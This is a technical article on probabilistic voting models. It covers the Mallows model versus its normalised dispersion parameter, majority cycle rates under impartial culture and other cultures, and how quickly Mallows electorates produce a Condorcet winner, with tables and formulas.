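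2. Try 0.75, halfway to 1. This gives 0.63, which is too high.
3. Try 0.625, halfway between the two. This gives 0.46, slightly too low.
4. Try 0.6875. This gives 0.55, so the answer is between 0.625 and 0.6875.

A few more steps lead to 0.653. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* tabulates such conversions, here restated for norm-φ:

| norm-φ | φ for 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
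| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.209 | 0.345 | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| 0.3 | 0.321 | 0.477 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 0.7 | 0.687 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.930 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.991 |

With five candidates, φ and norm-φ are nearly equal. As the number of candidates m grows, φ has to move towards 1 to keep norm-φ constant. Boehmer and colleagues prove that for large m, φ is approximately 1 − h/m, where h depends only on norm-φ. For norm-φ = 0.5, h is about 5.7, so an election with 1,000 candidates needs φ to be about 0.994.

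### Two ways to add a candidate

If we hold φ fixed, adding a candidate means adding one at the bottom of the reference order. With the insertion method, we could draw an election with ten candidates and then insert an eleventh into the existing ballots. Each new candidate is weaker than all the earlier ones and hardly affects those at the top.

Holding norm-φ fixed corresponds better to adding a candidate of random quality, who may land anywhere in the reference order. Voters then swap any two of the existing candidates more often than before. Finished ballots can't be extended this way, because φ itself has changed.

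A simple argument supports this second picture. If we delete candidates at random from a set of ballots, each surviving pair is a random pair from the original election, so the expected share of pairs on which voters disagree with the reference order stays the same. That share is half of norm-φ. The shortened ballots no longer follow a Mallows model exactly, so Boehmer and colleagues tested how closely they match one. They drew profiles of 100 rankings over 200 candidates, deleted random candidates until between 20 and 200 remained, and compared the plurality winner's number of first places with that in profiles drawn directly for the smaller number of candidates. The two procedures gave nearly identical results when norm-φ was held fixed. The results differed greatly when φ was held fixed instead, since random deletion removes strong candidates as well as weak ones.

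### What each version keeps stable

Suppose we start with five candidates and add more, holding either φ or norm-φ at 0.8. The formulas for first places and head-to-head contests give the following:

| | φ = 0.8, 5 candidates | 10 | 100 | norm-φ = 0.8, 5 candidates | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter puts the top candidate of the reference order first | 30% | 22% | 20% | 31% | 18% | 2% |
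| Voter keeps two neighbours in their reference order | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 50.5% |
| Voter puts the top candidate ahead of the bottom one | 66% | 81% | almost 100% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| Top candidate's average distance from first place, relative to IC | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

As candidates are added, a fixed φ keeps the top of the ballot and the comparison between any two given candidates stable. The top candidate's chance of being ranked first settles at 1 − φ, because candidates added at the bottom almost never come first. A fixed norm-φ keeps features of the whole ranking stable, such as how far down the ballot the top candidate lands on average and how often voters rank it above the bottom one.

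Boehmer and colleagues prove that if one version of the model "covers" a property that rises or falls steadily with φ, the other "cannot distinguish" it, so no such property can belong to both groups. They rescale each property to run from 0 to 1 over the possible values of φ. A version covers a property if, as the number of candidates grows, the rescaled property settles at a different level for each parameter value. A version cannot distinguish a property if it settles at the same level for every parameter value strictly between 0 and 1.

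The proof uses the fact that, as the number of candidates grows, keeping norm-φ fixed at any value above 0 requires φ to approach 1. The required φ therefore eventually exceeds any fixed φ below 1. If a property rises with φ and the normalised version covers it, its value at φ = 0.8 must eventually fall below the level for norm-φ = 0.1, then below the level for 0.01, and so on, so it tends to 0. The same happens at φ = 0.3 or 0.95, so these electorates become indistinguishable on that property.

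For tests of voting rules, the most important example is how often the top candidate of the reference order wins. In simulations with 1,000 profiles for each number of candidates, Boehmer and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grew, this candidate's chance of being the Borda, Condorcet or plurality winner stayed roughly constant at fixed φ and fell at fixed norm-φ. A researcher testing how well a rule works with many candidates could therefore find either a constant or a declining result for the same rule, depending only on which parameter stays fixed.

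### Football teams, songs and cyclists

Mathematics can't tell us which version is more realistic. Boehmer and colleagues looked for real rankings that come from one kind of source but vary widely in length, and chose three datasets:

- **American college football.** Each profile contains the rankings that different media outlets published in one week. Some outlets rank only the teams of one division, the FBS (118 to 132 teams), while others also rank those of a second, the FCS (239 to 258 teams in all).
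- **Spotify.** Each profile covers one country and one month, with a ranking for each day taken from the daily top 200 songs. Only songs that appear every day remain.
- **Tour de France.** Each profile is one year's race, with a ranking for each stage. Only cyclists who finished every stage remain, which in some years leaves fewer than 20.

Real data come without a reference order. The Kemeny ranking is the natural substitute, but it is computationally hard to find, so they used a faster measure that compares how often each candidate takes each position. It is 0 if all rankings are identical and 1 if they are as diverse as possible. If a fixed φ described these sources, the measure would fall towards 0 as the rankings got longer. In all three datasets it stayed about constant, as it does when norm-φ is fixed.

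In the Spotify data, the estimated φ is around 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. The formula for the expected swap distance converts both values to a norm-φ of about 0.10, so the higher φ doesn't mean that listeners' daily habits are more erratic where the list is longer. Someone who used the 0.6 estimated from the shorter lists to generate lists of 160 songs would get a norm-φ of less than 0.04, and therefore well under half the disagreement found in the real lists.

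For football, the researchers also checked the properties that a fixed φ would keep stable, using the plurality winner in place of the top candidate:

| | Outlets ranking FBS only | Outlets ranking both divisions | The same outlets, FBS teams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality winner's share of first places | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Plurality winner is also Borda winner | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Plurality winner is also Condorcet winner | 91% | 72% | 91% |
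| Plurality winner's average position, rescaled for the number of teams | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The values in the first three rows drop when the number of teams doubles, but the last row barely changes, as we would expect if norm-φ were fixed. The two groups of outlets might simply rank differently, so the right-hand column shows the second group's rankings restricted to the FBS teams. These restricted rankings look much like the first group's.

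I would put more weight on football than on the other two datasets.

The number of songs left in a Spotify profile depends on how much the chart changed that month, and the number of cyclists depends on how hard the race was, so a ranking's length is related to its content. Football outlets decide beforehand how many teams to rank. None of the three datasets comes from an election, and most election ballots list far fewer candidates.

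### Two errors in experiments

The first error is to hold φ fixed while varying the number of candidates, and then credit the result to that number. Boehmer and colleagues take their example from *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi, 2014), which tested an algorithm for finding the reference order from pairwise comparisons. The algorithm sorts the candidates, repeating each comparison until there is enough evidence to decide it. With ten candidates, it beat an older statistical method when φ was small. With 20 candidates and the same four values of φ, its advantage was "even more pronounced" and extended to larger values of φ.

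The formula shows how much the electorates had changed in the meantime:

| φ | norm-φ with 10 candidates | norm-φ with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

At φ = 0.7, the longer rankings have about as much relative disagreement as the shorter ones at φ = 0.54. An algorithm that does well whenever disagreement is low would therefore seem to improve with more candidates. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary algorithm, A, that beats another, B, whenever disagreement is below a third of its maximum. A might win for φ below 0.4 with ten candidates and below 0.6 with 20, even though its strengths haven't changed.

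Normalising doesn't fully solve the problem when an algorithm has to find the whole reference order. The algorithm must tell neighbours apart, and the guarantee that Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove depends on the margin between neighbours, (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). This margin stays constant if φ is fixed, but if norm-φ is fixed at 0.5, it shrinks from 0.21 with ten candidates to 0.12 with 20, and telling two neighbours apart then takes about three times as many comparisons. Whichever parameter is fixed, changing the number of candidates also changes something else, so a claim about how an algorithm scales is much safer if it holds in both cases.

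The second error is to assume that drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1, or using evenly spaced values, covers the range from unanimity to IC evenly. According to the conversion table, half of all uniform draws give a norm-φ below 0.5 with five candidates, 65 percent do with ten, and 95 percent do with 100. With 100 candidates, 72 percent of draws fall below 0.1. An average over such draws mostly describes electorates that nearly agree, where a voting rule has little opportunity to fail. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) likewise describes a transition from identical to random votes that becomes more abrupt with every added candidate.

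Both habits were common. Boehmer and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2010 to 2023 and found the Mallows model in 28.5 percent of those with experiments on ranked ballots, often with evenly spaced values of φ. They also noticed a trend towards larger values, which makes sense because with many candidates, values below about 0.8 produce fairly similar votes. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* lists several papers with one habit or the other but doesn't dispute their broad conclusions.

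Comparing estimates of φ across questions of different lengths is risky for the same reason. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that asks people to rank five conventional television advertisements and, separately, 25 provocative ones. It estimates φ at 0.5 for the conventional set and 0.9 for the provocative set, and concludes that the provocative ones divide opinion far more. The norm-φ values are 0.50 and 0.70. The provocative advertisements are still more divisive, but a φ of about 0.82 with 25 advertisements represents the same relative disagreement as a φ of 0.5 with five.

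An experiment with a single, small number of candidates avoids most of this problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses five candidates and φ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to norm-φ values of 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. Its results would still not carry over to 50 candidates at the same φ. Readers also have to check which parameter φ denotes in each paper, since *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) uses the normalised model but writes norm-φ as φ.

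Boehmer and colleagues generally recommend norm-φ, but they expect the classic version to fit better when longer lists add weaker candidates. Their example is websites that list the best smartphones, where a top 20 presumably adds worse phones to a top 10. An election where all the added candidates are fringe candidates would be similar. When it is unclear what kind of candidates are being added, a researcher can run both versions, as *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) does with the same five parameter values for each.

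## How often does majority rule break down under impartial culture, and is that the worst case?

Guilbaud found that under impartial culture (IC), large electorates choosing among three candidates produce a majority cycle 8.8 percent of the time. Voters under IC are as divided as the Mallows model allows, but 8.8 percent is the maximum for large electorates only under certain conditions, and without them cycles can be far more common.

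### The cycle rate for three candidates

With three candidates, whether a cycle occurs depends on three head-to-head contests. We can score each voter +1 for yes and −1 for no on three questions: is a above b, is b above c, and is c above a?

| Ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a > c > b | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| b > a > c | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| b > c > a | −1 | +1 | +1 |
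| c > a > b | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| c > b > a | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The sum of a column over all voters is the margin in that contest. The questions compare the candidates in circular order, so the majority preferences form a cycle exactly when all three margins have the same sign.

Under IC each column averages zero. Any two columns agree in two of the six rankings and differ in the other four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. As the electorate grows, the three margins become jointly normal with the same correlations, by the central limit theorem. Harrison-Trainor (2020) works this out for any number of candidates in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*.

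Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is a classical result. For r = −1/3 this is 39.2 percent. Among three margins, either exactly one pair has matching signs or all three pairs do, and in the latter case there is a cycle. If C is the probability of a cycle, the expected number of matching pairs is therefore 1 + 2C. It is also the sum of the three pair probabilities, which gives

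C = 1/4 + (1/2π) × (arcsin r₁ + arcsin r₂ + arcsin r₃)

With all three correlations at −1/3, C = 0.250 − 0.162 = 0.088. The probability is 4.4 percent for each of the two possible cycles and 15.2 percent for each of the six transitive outcomes. If the three margins were independent, all eight outcomes would be equally likely and cycles would occur 25 percent of the time. Cycles are rarer than that because no single ballot has three equal signs.

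Guilbaud's 5.6 percent for three voters rises to 6.9 percent with five and 8.2 percent with fifteen. These examples use odd numbers of voters because even numbers also allow ties. With 100 voters, any given pair of candidates ties about 8 percent of the time. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) compares odd and even electorates under impartial culture with three candidates. A given candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner is already close to its limit for odd electorates, but noticeably lower for even ones.

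### Why adding voters doesn't remove the cycles

Under IC, a larger electorate does not average out the accidents that produce a cycle, because every pair of candidates is tied in the population and there is no underlying majority for the sample to reveal. With n voters, each margin has a standard deviation of √n votes, which is 100 votes for 10,000 voters and 1,000 for a million. All three margins grow at the same rate, and a cycle depends only on their signs.

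A slight lean changes this. If 51 percent of the population prefers a to b, a's expected lead is 200 votes with 10,000 voters and 20,000 votes with a million. Those leads are 2 and 20 standard deviations, respectively, so b practically never wins the larger contest.

Cycles are more common in elections that are close even by IC standards. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* studies IC electorates in which every head-to-head contest is almost tied. When all three margins are tiny compared with √n, their normal density is nearly flat over that range, so the eight possible combinations of pairwise winners are about equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the cycle rate rises to 25 percent. The 8.8 percent figure is an average over all IC elections, including those with much wider margins.

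### More candidates

For m candidates, the probability that a very large IC electorate has a Condorcet winner is

P(m) = (m/√π) ∫ e^(−t²) × (1 − Φ(t))^(m−1) dt

The integral runs from −∞ to ∞, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Caizergues and colleagues credit Robert May with making the link between this integral and voting explicit in 1971.

Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, reaches the same formula with a method from Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022). Each voter draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every candidate and ranks the candidates from lowest number to highest, which makes all rankings equally likely. Once the voters' numbers for a are fixed, each rival's contest with a depends only on that rival's own numbers, so the m − 1 contests are independent.

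In a large electorate, a's numbers affect the result only through a single quantity t, which measures how unlucky a was overall. The density of t is e^(−t²)/√π, and for a given t, a beats any particular rival with probability 1 − Φ(t). Raising this probability to the power m − 1 gives the chance that a beats every rival, integrating over t averages over a's luck, and multiplying by m allows for any candidate to be the winner.

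| Candidates | No Condorcet winner under IC, very large electorate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 6 | 31.5% |
| 8 | 41.5% |
| 10 | 48.9% |
| 20 | 68.1% |
| 50 | 84.3% |
| 100 | 91.2% |

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every added candidate and tends to zero. With four or more candidates, a profile can have both a Condorcet winner and a cycle, for instance if *a* beats every other candidate while *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*. Cycles of some kind are therefore more common than the table suggests.

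The chance of having no Condorcet winner is exactly twice as high with four candidates as with three. Four candidates form four groups of three, and each group has a cycle 8.8 percent of the time. In every possible pattern of majorities, the number of cyclic groups is one if no candidate beats all the others, plus one if no candidate loses to all the others. Reversing every ballot exchanges these two conditions, so they are equally likely under IC. The average number of cyclic groups is therefore twice the chance of having no Condorcet winner, and it also equals four times 8.8 percent.

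May's integral assumes that the number of candidates, m, stays fixed while the number of voters, n, grows without limit. Pittel lets both grow. If n is far larger than m⁴, the integral still holds with an error of order m²/√n, and the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero. This condition requires far more than 10,000 voters for ten candidates and far more than 100 million for 100 candidates. Pittel leaves open whether fewer voters would be enough.

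Sauermann studies the opposite case, where a few voters choose among many options, as when friends look for a holiday rental. With 2k − 1 voters and m candidates, the chance of a Condorcet winner under IC falls in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters, a case May had already solved, it is about 2.78/√m, or roughly 28 percent with 100 candidates, compared with 8.8 percent for the large electorate in the table. For five or more voters, even the rate of decline had been unknown for about fifty years.

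### Which cultures keep their cycles?

Tsetlin and colleagues asked which other cultures still produce cycles when the electorate is very large. Their main assumption is that the culture's own majority preferences are transitive, including ties. This means that if at least half of the population favours x over y, and at least half favours y over z, then at least half must favour x over z.

Suppose such a culture has a majority for a over b. Then it must also have a majority for a over c or for c over b, because otherwise b would be at least level with c, and c with a, so b would have to be at least level with a. If the majority favours a over c, one of the two possible cycles requires the sample to favour c over a, and the other requires it to favour b over a. Both become ever less likely as voters are added, so the cycle rate goes to zero. The same argument works if the majority favours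 c over b. Under the transitivity assumption, the cycle rate can therefore stay above zero as voters are added only if all three pairs are tied in the culture.

Each pair can lean either way or be tied, which makes 27 combinations. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari calculate the limiting chance of a Condorcet winner for each of them. In terms of cycles, their results are:

| Majority preferences in the culture | Combinations | Cycle rate in a very large electorate |
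|---|---|---|
| Transitive, and at least one pair not tied | 12 | 0 |
| All three pairs tied | 1 | 0 to 8.8% |
| One pair not tied, the third candidate tied with both | 6 | from 0 to just under 50% |
| a over b and b over c, but a and c tied (or the same with other labels) | 6 | 50% |
| A full cycle | 2 | 100% |

Any Mallows culture with φ below 1 belongs in the top row. Tsetlin and colleagues' assumption rules out the bottom three rows, including some cultures that count as cyclic only because of a tie.

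Among the cultures in the row where all pairs are tied, IC has the highest cycle rate. The arcsine formula applies to all of them, but with different correlations. A voter gives the same answer to "is a above b?" and "is b above c?" exactly when b is in the middle of the ranking, so the correlation between those answers is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that b is in the middle. Exactly one candidate is in the middle of each ranking, so the three values of q add up to 1 and the three correlations add up to −1. Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, with this total fixed, the sum of the arcsines is largest when all three correlations are equal, as they are under IC.

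| Chance that a, b and c are in the middle | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% (IC) | 8.8% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 8.3% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 4.1% |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 |

In the last row, half of the population holds a > b > c and the other half holds the reverse. Whichever camp has more voters in the sample wins every contest, so there is never a cycle. The cycle rate barely falls at first as b moves towards the middle, so a culture can differ noticeably from IC and still have almost as many cycles, as long as every pair stays exactly tied in the population.

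The theorem also covers voters who rank some candidates as equal. Tsetlin and colleagues were responding partly to a 1995 simulation by Jones and three co-authors, in which allowing such ties lowered the cycle rate from 8.8 to 5.6 percent with three candidates and 1,000,001 voters. Jones and co-authors argued that their ballots were more realistic and brought theory closer to the rarity of real cycles. But if every departure from IC with transitive majorities lowers the rate, a lower rate is no evidence that the new assumptions are realistic.

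For more than three candidates, Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that IC is still the worst case, but they consider a proof intractable. The three-candidate theorem applies to each group of three separately, so among cultures with transitive majorities, IC produces the largest expected number of cyclic groups. This doesn't prove the conjecture, which concerns the chance of at least one cycle, because a culture with fewer cyclic groups on average might spread them over more elections.

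One argument for the conjecture is that relabelling the candidates doesn't change the overall cycle rate, so the worst culture should treat them all alike. This is plausible but doesn't prove the conjecture, because a symmetric problem can have an asymmetric solution. Sauermann still described the claim as a conjecture in 2022.

### Small departures from IC

In Williamson and Sargent's model, making one ranking slightly more probable is enough to remove the cycles from a large electorate. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that other slight departures from IC can have the same effect or the opposite one. It is an appendix to List and Goodin's work on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns voters who are slightly more likely to favour the correct option than any other.

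List calls IC a "rather unstable limiting case". In one of List's examples, the ranking c > a > b loses a small probability ε and a > b > c gains it. Candidates a and b are still tied, but both now lead c, and the cycle rate again goes to zero, however small ε is. But if a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b each gain a little at the expense of their reverses, the culture itself becomes cyclic and the cycle rate goes to 100 percent.

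List expects departures that remove cycles to be more typical, partly because their conditions are less demanding. A large sample of IC voters is itself a small random departure from equal shares, and its majorities form a cycle 8.8 percent of the time. So about 91 percent of small departures in a random direction send the cycle rate to zero, and about 9 percent send it to 100 percent.

Other departures do neither. Suppose we move probability ε from b > a > c to a > b > c. Then a leads b, while c is still tied with both. This is the third row of the table of 27 combinations, and the cycle rate goes to 1/4 − arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 19.6 percent. An arbitrarily small change more than doubles the limit, although the new culture would not ordinarily be called cyclic.

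These limits may require a very large electorate. Tsetlin and colleagues calculate that if the population margin is at least 10 percentage points for every pair of candidates, 951 voters are enough to keep the risk of a cycle among three candidates below about 0.3 percent. With margins of one point, keeping the risk that low takes roughly 100 times as many voters.

### Electorates with more cycles than IC

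For an electorate of fixed size, IC isn't the worst case even among cultures with transitive majorities. Tsetlin and colleagues give a counterexample themselves:

- a > b > c has probability 1/2 + 2ε;
- c > a > b has probability 1/4 − ε;
- b > c > a has probability 1/4 − ε.

About three quarters of the population prefer a to b, and about three quarters prefer b to c. A very slight majority prefers a to c, so the culture is transitive. In a sample, the first two majorities are almost certain to appear, but the contest between a and c is close to a coin toss. Whenever c wins it, there is a cycle. With ε = 0.001, a leads c by 50.2 to 49.8 percent, and the cycle rate develops as follows:

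| Voters | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| 101 | 48% |
| 10,001 | 34% |
| 100,001 | 10% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.003% |

This culture produces more cycles than IC even with 100,000 voters. A smaller ε would keep the rate high in larger electorates. Cycles are less common in a very small committee, because the first two majorities are then uncertain too. With three voters the rate is about 19 percent.

If we also drop the requirement of transitive majorities, the worst culture is known exactly. Sauermann considers the m rankings that list the candidates in the same circular order, each starting with a different candidate, and gives each ranking probability 1/m. For three candidates these are a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Only the ranking that starts with b puts b above a, so b can be the Condorcet winner only if more than half of the voters submit that ranking. The same holds for every other candidate.

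No culture produces a Condorcet winner less often than the circular culture. A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner. Sauermann proves that, for any odd number of voters, such a majority is least likely when every candidate has the same chance of a first place. The circular culture gives candidates equal chances and produces a Condorcet winner only when there is such a majority, so it meets this minimum. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had stated the same minimum earlier but only sketched the proof for more than three candidates.

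| Voters | Candidates | Condorcet winner under IC | Condorcet winner in the circular culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| 9 | 3 | 92.2% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| 9 | 5 | 77.6% | 9.8% |

With 101 voters and three candidates, the circular culture has a Condorcet winner less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent under IC. Sauermann presents this as refuting William Gehrlein's claim that evenly balanced preferences, such as those under IC, give the lowest chance of a Condorcet winner. The circular culture treats all candidates alike, but it can split voters very unevenly between two of them. With ten candidates, 90 percent of voters prefer each candidate to the next one round the circle.

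### What "worst case" can mean

Sauermann's result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, because the theorem excludes cyclic cultures. For three candidates that exclusion is fairly mild, since only 1/16 of all possible cultures have a full majority cycle. This share equals the limiting cycle rate under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), because drawing a very large electorate under IAC amounts to picking the six ranking shares uniformly from all possible combinations. For the other cultures, apart from those with exact ties, the cycle rate goes to zero as the electorate grows.

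The requirement of a large electorate is harder to satisfy in practice. No fixed number of voters is large enough for every culture, because the number needed depends on how close the closest contest is. A real election has a fixed number of voters and an unknown culture, so its risk of a cycle isn't guaranteed to be at most 8.8 percent. That ceiling is proven only as the number of voters grows without bound, with three candidates and transitive majorities.

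This also affects Guilbaud's use of IC as a null hypothesis, where an excess of cycles over the IC rate points to a specific cause. The population's majority preferences may themselves form a cycle. Or they may be transitive, with two lopsided contests and one near tie, and the cycles would disappear if enough additional people voted.

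## How quickly does a Mallows electorate settle on one winner?

A Mallows population with φ below 1 has no cyclic majorities and no exact ties, so any cycles in a sample of voters eventually disappear as the sample grows. The first candidate in the reference order then wins under nearly every common voting rule. This takes a few dozen voters at φ = 0.5, but more than 200,000 at φ = 0.99.

### Why the first candidate wins

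Let a and b be the first and second candidates in the reference order. A voter ranks a above b with probability 1/(1 + φ), as with any two neighbours in that order, and ranks a above each of the remaining candidates with a higher probability. All of these probabilities are more than one half for any φ below 1.

As the electorate grows, the share of voters who prefer a to x approaches the probability that a single voter does, so the chance that a doesn't beat x goes to zero. The chance that a fails to beat at least one of its m − 1 rivals is at most the sum of these individual chances, so it also goes to zero. In a large electorate, a is therefore almost certainly the Condorcet winner, which every Condorcet extension elects.

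Under any rule that awards points by position on the ballot, a has the highest expected score. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that if a ranking has x above a, swapping the two makes it at least 1/φ times as likely, even if they are not neighbours in the reference order. If x is among a voter's top k candidates and a isn't, the swap produces a more likely ranking with a in the top k and x outside it. So a is more likely than x to make the top k, for every k from 1 to m − 1. A candidate's plurality score is the number of voters who rank it first. Its Borda score is that number plus the number who rank it in their top two, and so on up to the top m − 1. Any other rule that awards points by position adds up the same counts with different weights.

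The swap argument also applies to instant-runoff voting, which counts first places among the remaining candidates. If x comes first among them on some ballot, swapping x and a puts a first instead. In every round, a's expected number of first places is therefore higher than that of any other remaining candidate. In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) calls a candidate a Super Condorcet Winner if its share of first places is above average in every group of candidates that includes it, and proves that instant-runoff voting always elects such a candidate. By the swap argument, a is almost always a Super Condorcet Winner in a large Mallows electorate.

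With three candidates and φ = 0.5, a large electorate comes close to these values:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Last places | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Borda points per voter | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Support in worst head-to-head contest | 66.7% | 33.3% | 23.8% |

Voting rules agree far less often under impartial culture (IC) than under the Mallows model. *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, by Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, cites results for large IC electorates with three candidates. All rules that award points by position elect the same candidate 53 percent of the time. Including elimination rules and Condorcet extensions lowers this to 50 percent. For Mallows electorates, the paper proves that the probability of agreement rises quickly with the number of voters.

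### How many voters it takes

The contest between a and b is the closest one a has to win. Each voter adds 1 to a's margin with probability 1/(1 + φ) and otherwise subtracts 1. With n voters, the margin has mean n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) and standard deviation 2√(nφ)/(1 + φ). The mean is therefore z standard deviations above zero, where

z = (1 − φ)√n / (2√φ)

By the normal approximation, a beats b with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the same function as in May's integral. With φ = 0.8 and 51 voters, z is 0.80 and the probability is 0.79. With 1,001 voters, z is 3.5 and the probability is above 0.999. Raising φ to 0.95 with 1,001 voters lowers z to 0.81 and the probability to 0.79.

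| φ | a beats b, 51 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters | Voters needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 45 |
| 0.8 | 79% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 430 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 95% | almost 100% | 1,950 |
| 0.95 | 57% | 79% | 99% | 8,200 |
| 0.99 | 51% | 56% | 69% | 214,000 |

Solving for n gives the formula for the last column, n = 4φz²/(1 − φ)², with z = 2.33 for 99 percent. Near φ = 1, the number of voters needed grows as 1/(1 − φ)², so it roughly quadruples when the distance to IC is halved.

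Caragiannis and colleagues get the same growth rate without the normal approximation. Let δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the top candidate's smallest expected lead per voter over any rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the top candidate's chance of failing to beat a given rival is at most exp(−nδ²/2). The paper gives the exponent as −2nδ², which makes the bound too small because each vote changes the margin by +1 or −1, a range of 2. The error understates the required number of voters by a factor of four but doesn't affect the growth rate.

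To be the Condorcet winner, a must beat the other candidates as well as b. With three candidates, φ = 0.8 and 51 voters, a beats b 79 percent of the time, c 91 percent of the time, and both about 73 percent of the time. As the electorate grows, a's chance of being the Condorcet winner quickly comes to depend almost entirely on its contest with b. With 1,001 voters, b has about one chance in 5,000 of beating a, while c's chance is a few in a billion.

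Borda and plurality settle more slowly than the head-to-head contest. With three candidates and φ = 0.8, a needs about 430 voters to finish ahead of b 99 percent of the time head to head, 490 under Borda and 590 under plurality. With ten candidates, the head-to-head figure is still 430, but the plurality figure rises to about 1,080 because a smaller share of voters put either a or b first. If there are many candidates and φ is close to 1, a's share of first places is about 1 − φ, and the number of voters needed under plurality grows as 1/(1 − φ)³. At some electorate sizes, therefore, the Condorcet extensions have mostly settled on a and plurality hasn't.

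The number of candidates matters much more if we hold the normalised dispersion fixed, because φ then moves towards 1 as we add candidates. At norm-φ = 0.5, an electorate needs about 120 voters for a to beat b 99 percent of the time with ten candidates, and about 7,000 with 100.

### The exact rate of convergence

Caizergues and colleagues note that the probability of a Condorcet winner in the Mallows model has received little attention, probably because the limit is trivial. They consider the speed of convergence much more interesting and calculate it with analytic combinatorics, which turns a counting problem into a question about polynomials.

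Suppose we want the probability that c, the last of three candidates, is the Condorcet winner at φ = 0.5. For each voter, it is enough to know which rivals are above c. We can mark a's presence there with x and b's with y:

P(x, y) = (3 + 4x + 2y + 12xy)/21

The 3 stands for the two rankings that start with c, with probabilities 2/21 and 1/21. The 12xy stands for the two that end with c. The calculation then goes as follows:

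1. Raise P to the power n. The coefficient of xⁱyʲ is the probability that exactly i voters prefer a to c and exactly j prefer b to c.
2. Add up the coefficients for which i and j are both below n/2. The total is the probability that c beats both rivals. For three voters it is 657/9,261, or 7.1 percent.
3. For a large n, rewrite the total as an integral around a loop in the complex plane. If the loop passes through a particular point, the saddle point, nearly all of the integral comes from the area around it, which gives a short formula.

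The saddle point corresponds to a reweighting of the rankings under which c, the last candidate, would expect exactly half of the votes against each rival. In this example, the formula implies that each additional voter multiplies c's chance of winning by about 0.84, apart from a factor that changes more slowly, so the chance falls exponentially.

With four candidates, the reweighting that ties the last candidate with the top two also ties it with the third. For the last candidate to win, the electorate must be so unusual that all four candidates are evenly matched.

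For the first candidate, the main risk is failing to beat b. With three candidates, Caizergues and colleagues find that a fails to be the Condorcet winner with a probability close to

√(2/(πn)) × φ^⌈n/2⌉ / (1 − φ) × (2/(1 + φ))ⁿ

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Apart from the square root, two more voters multiply this by 4φ/(1 + φ)², which is the same as 1 − δ². The factor is 0.89 at φ = 0.5 and 0.9993 at φ = 0.95, so the decline is exponential in both cases but extremely slow in the second.

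Caizergues and colleagues illustrate both formulas with three candidates and a rate of ρ = log 2, which is φ = 0.5. The probabilities for electorates of different sizes show how far apart the two cultures are:

| Voters | First candidate is Condorcet winner, φ = 0.5 | Last candidate is, φ = 0.5 | Any given candidate is, IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 66.9% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
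| 11 | 86.0% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| 31 | 97.2% | 0.02% | 30.5% |
| 101 | 99.97% | below one in a billion | 30.4% |

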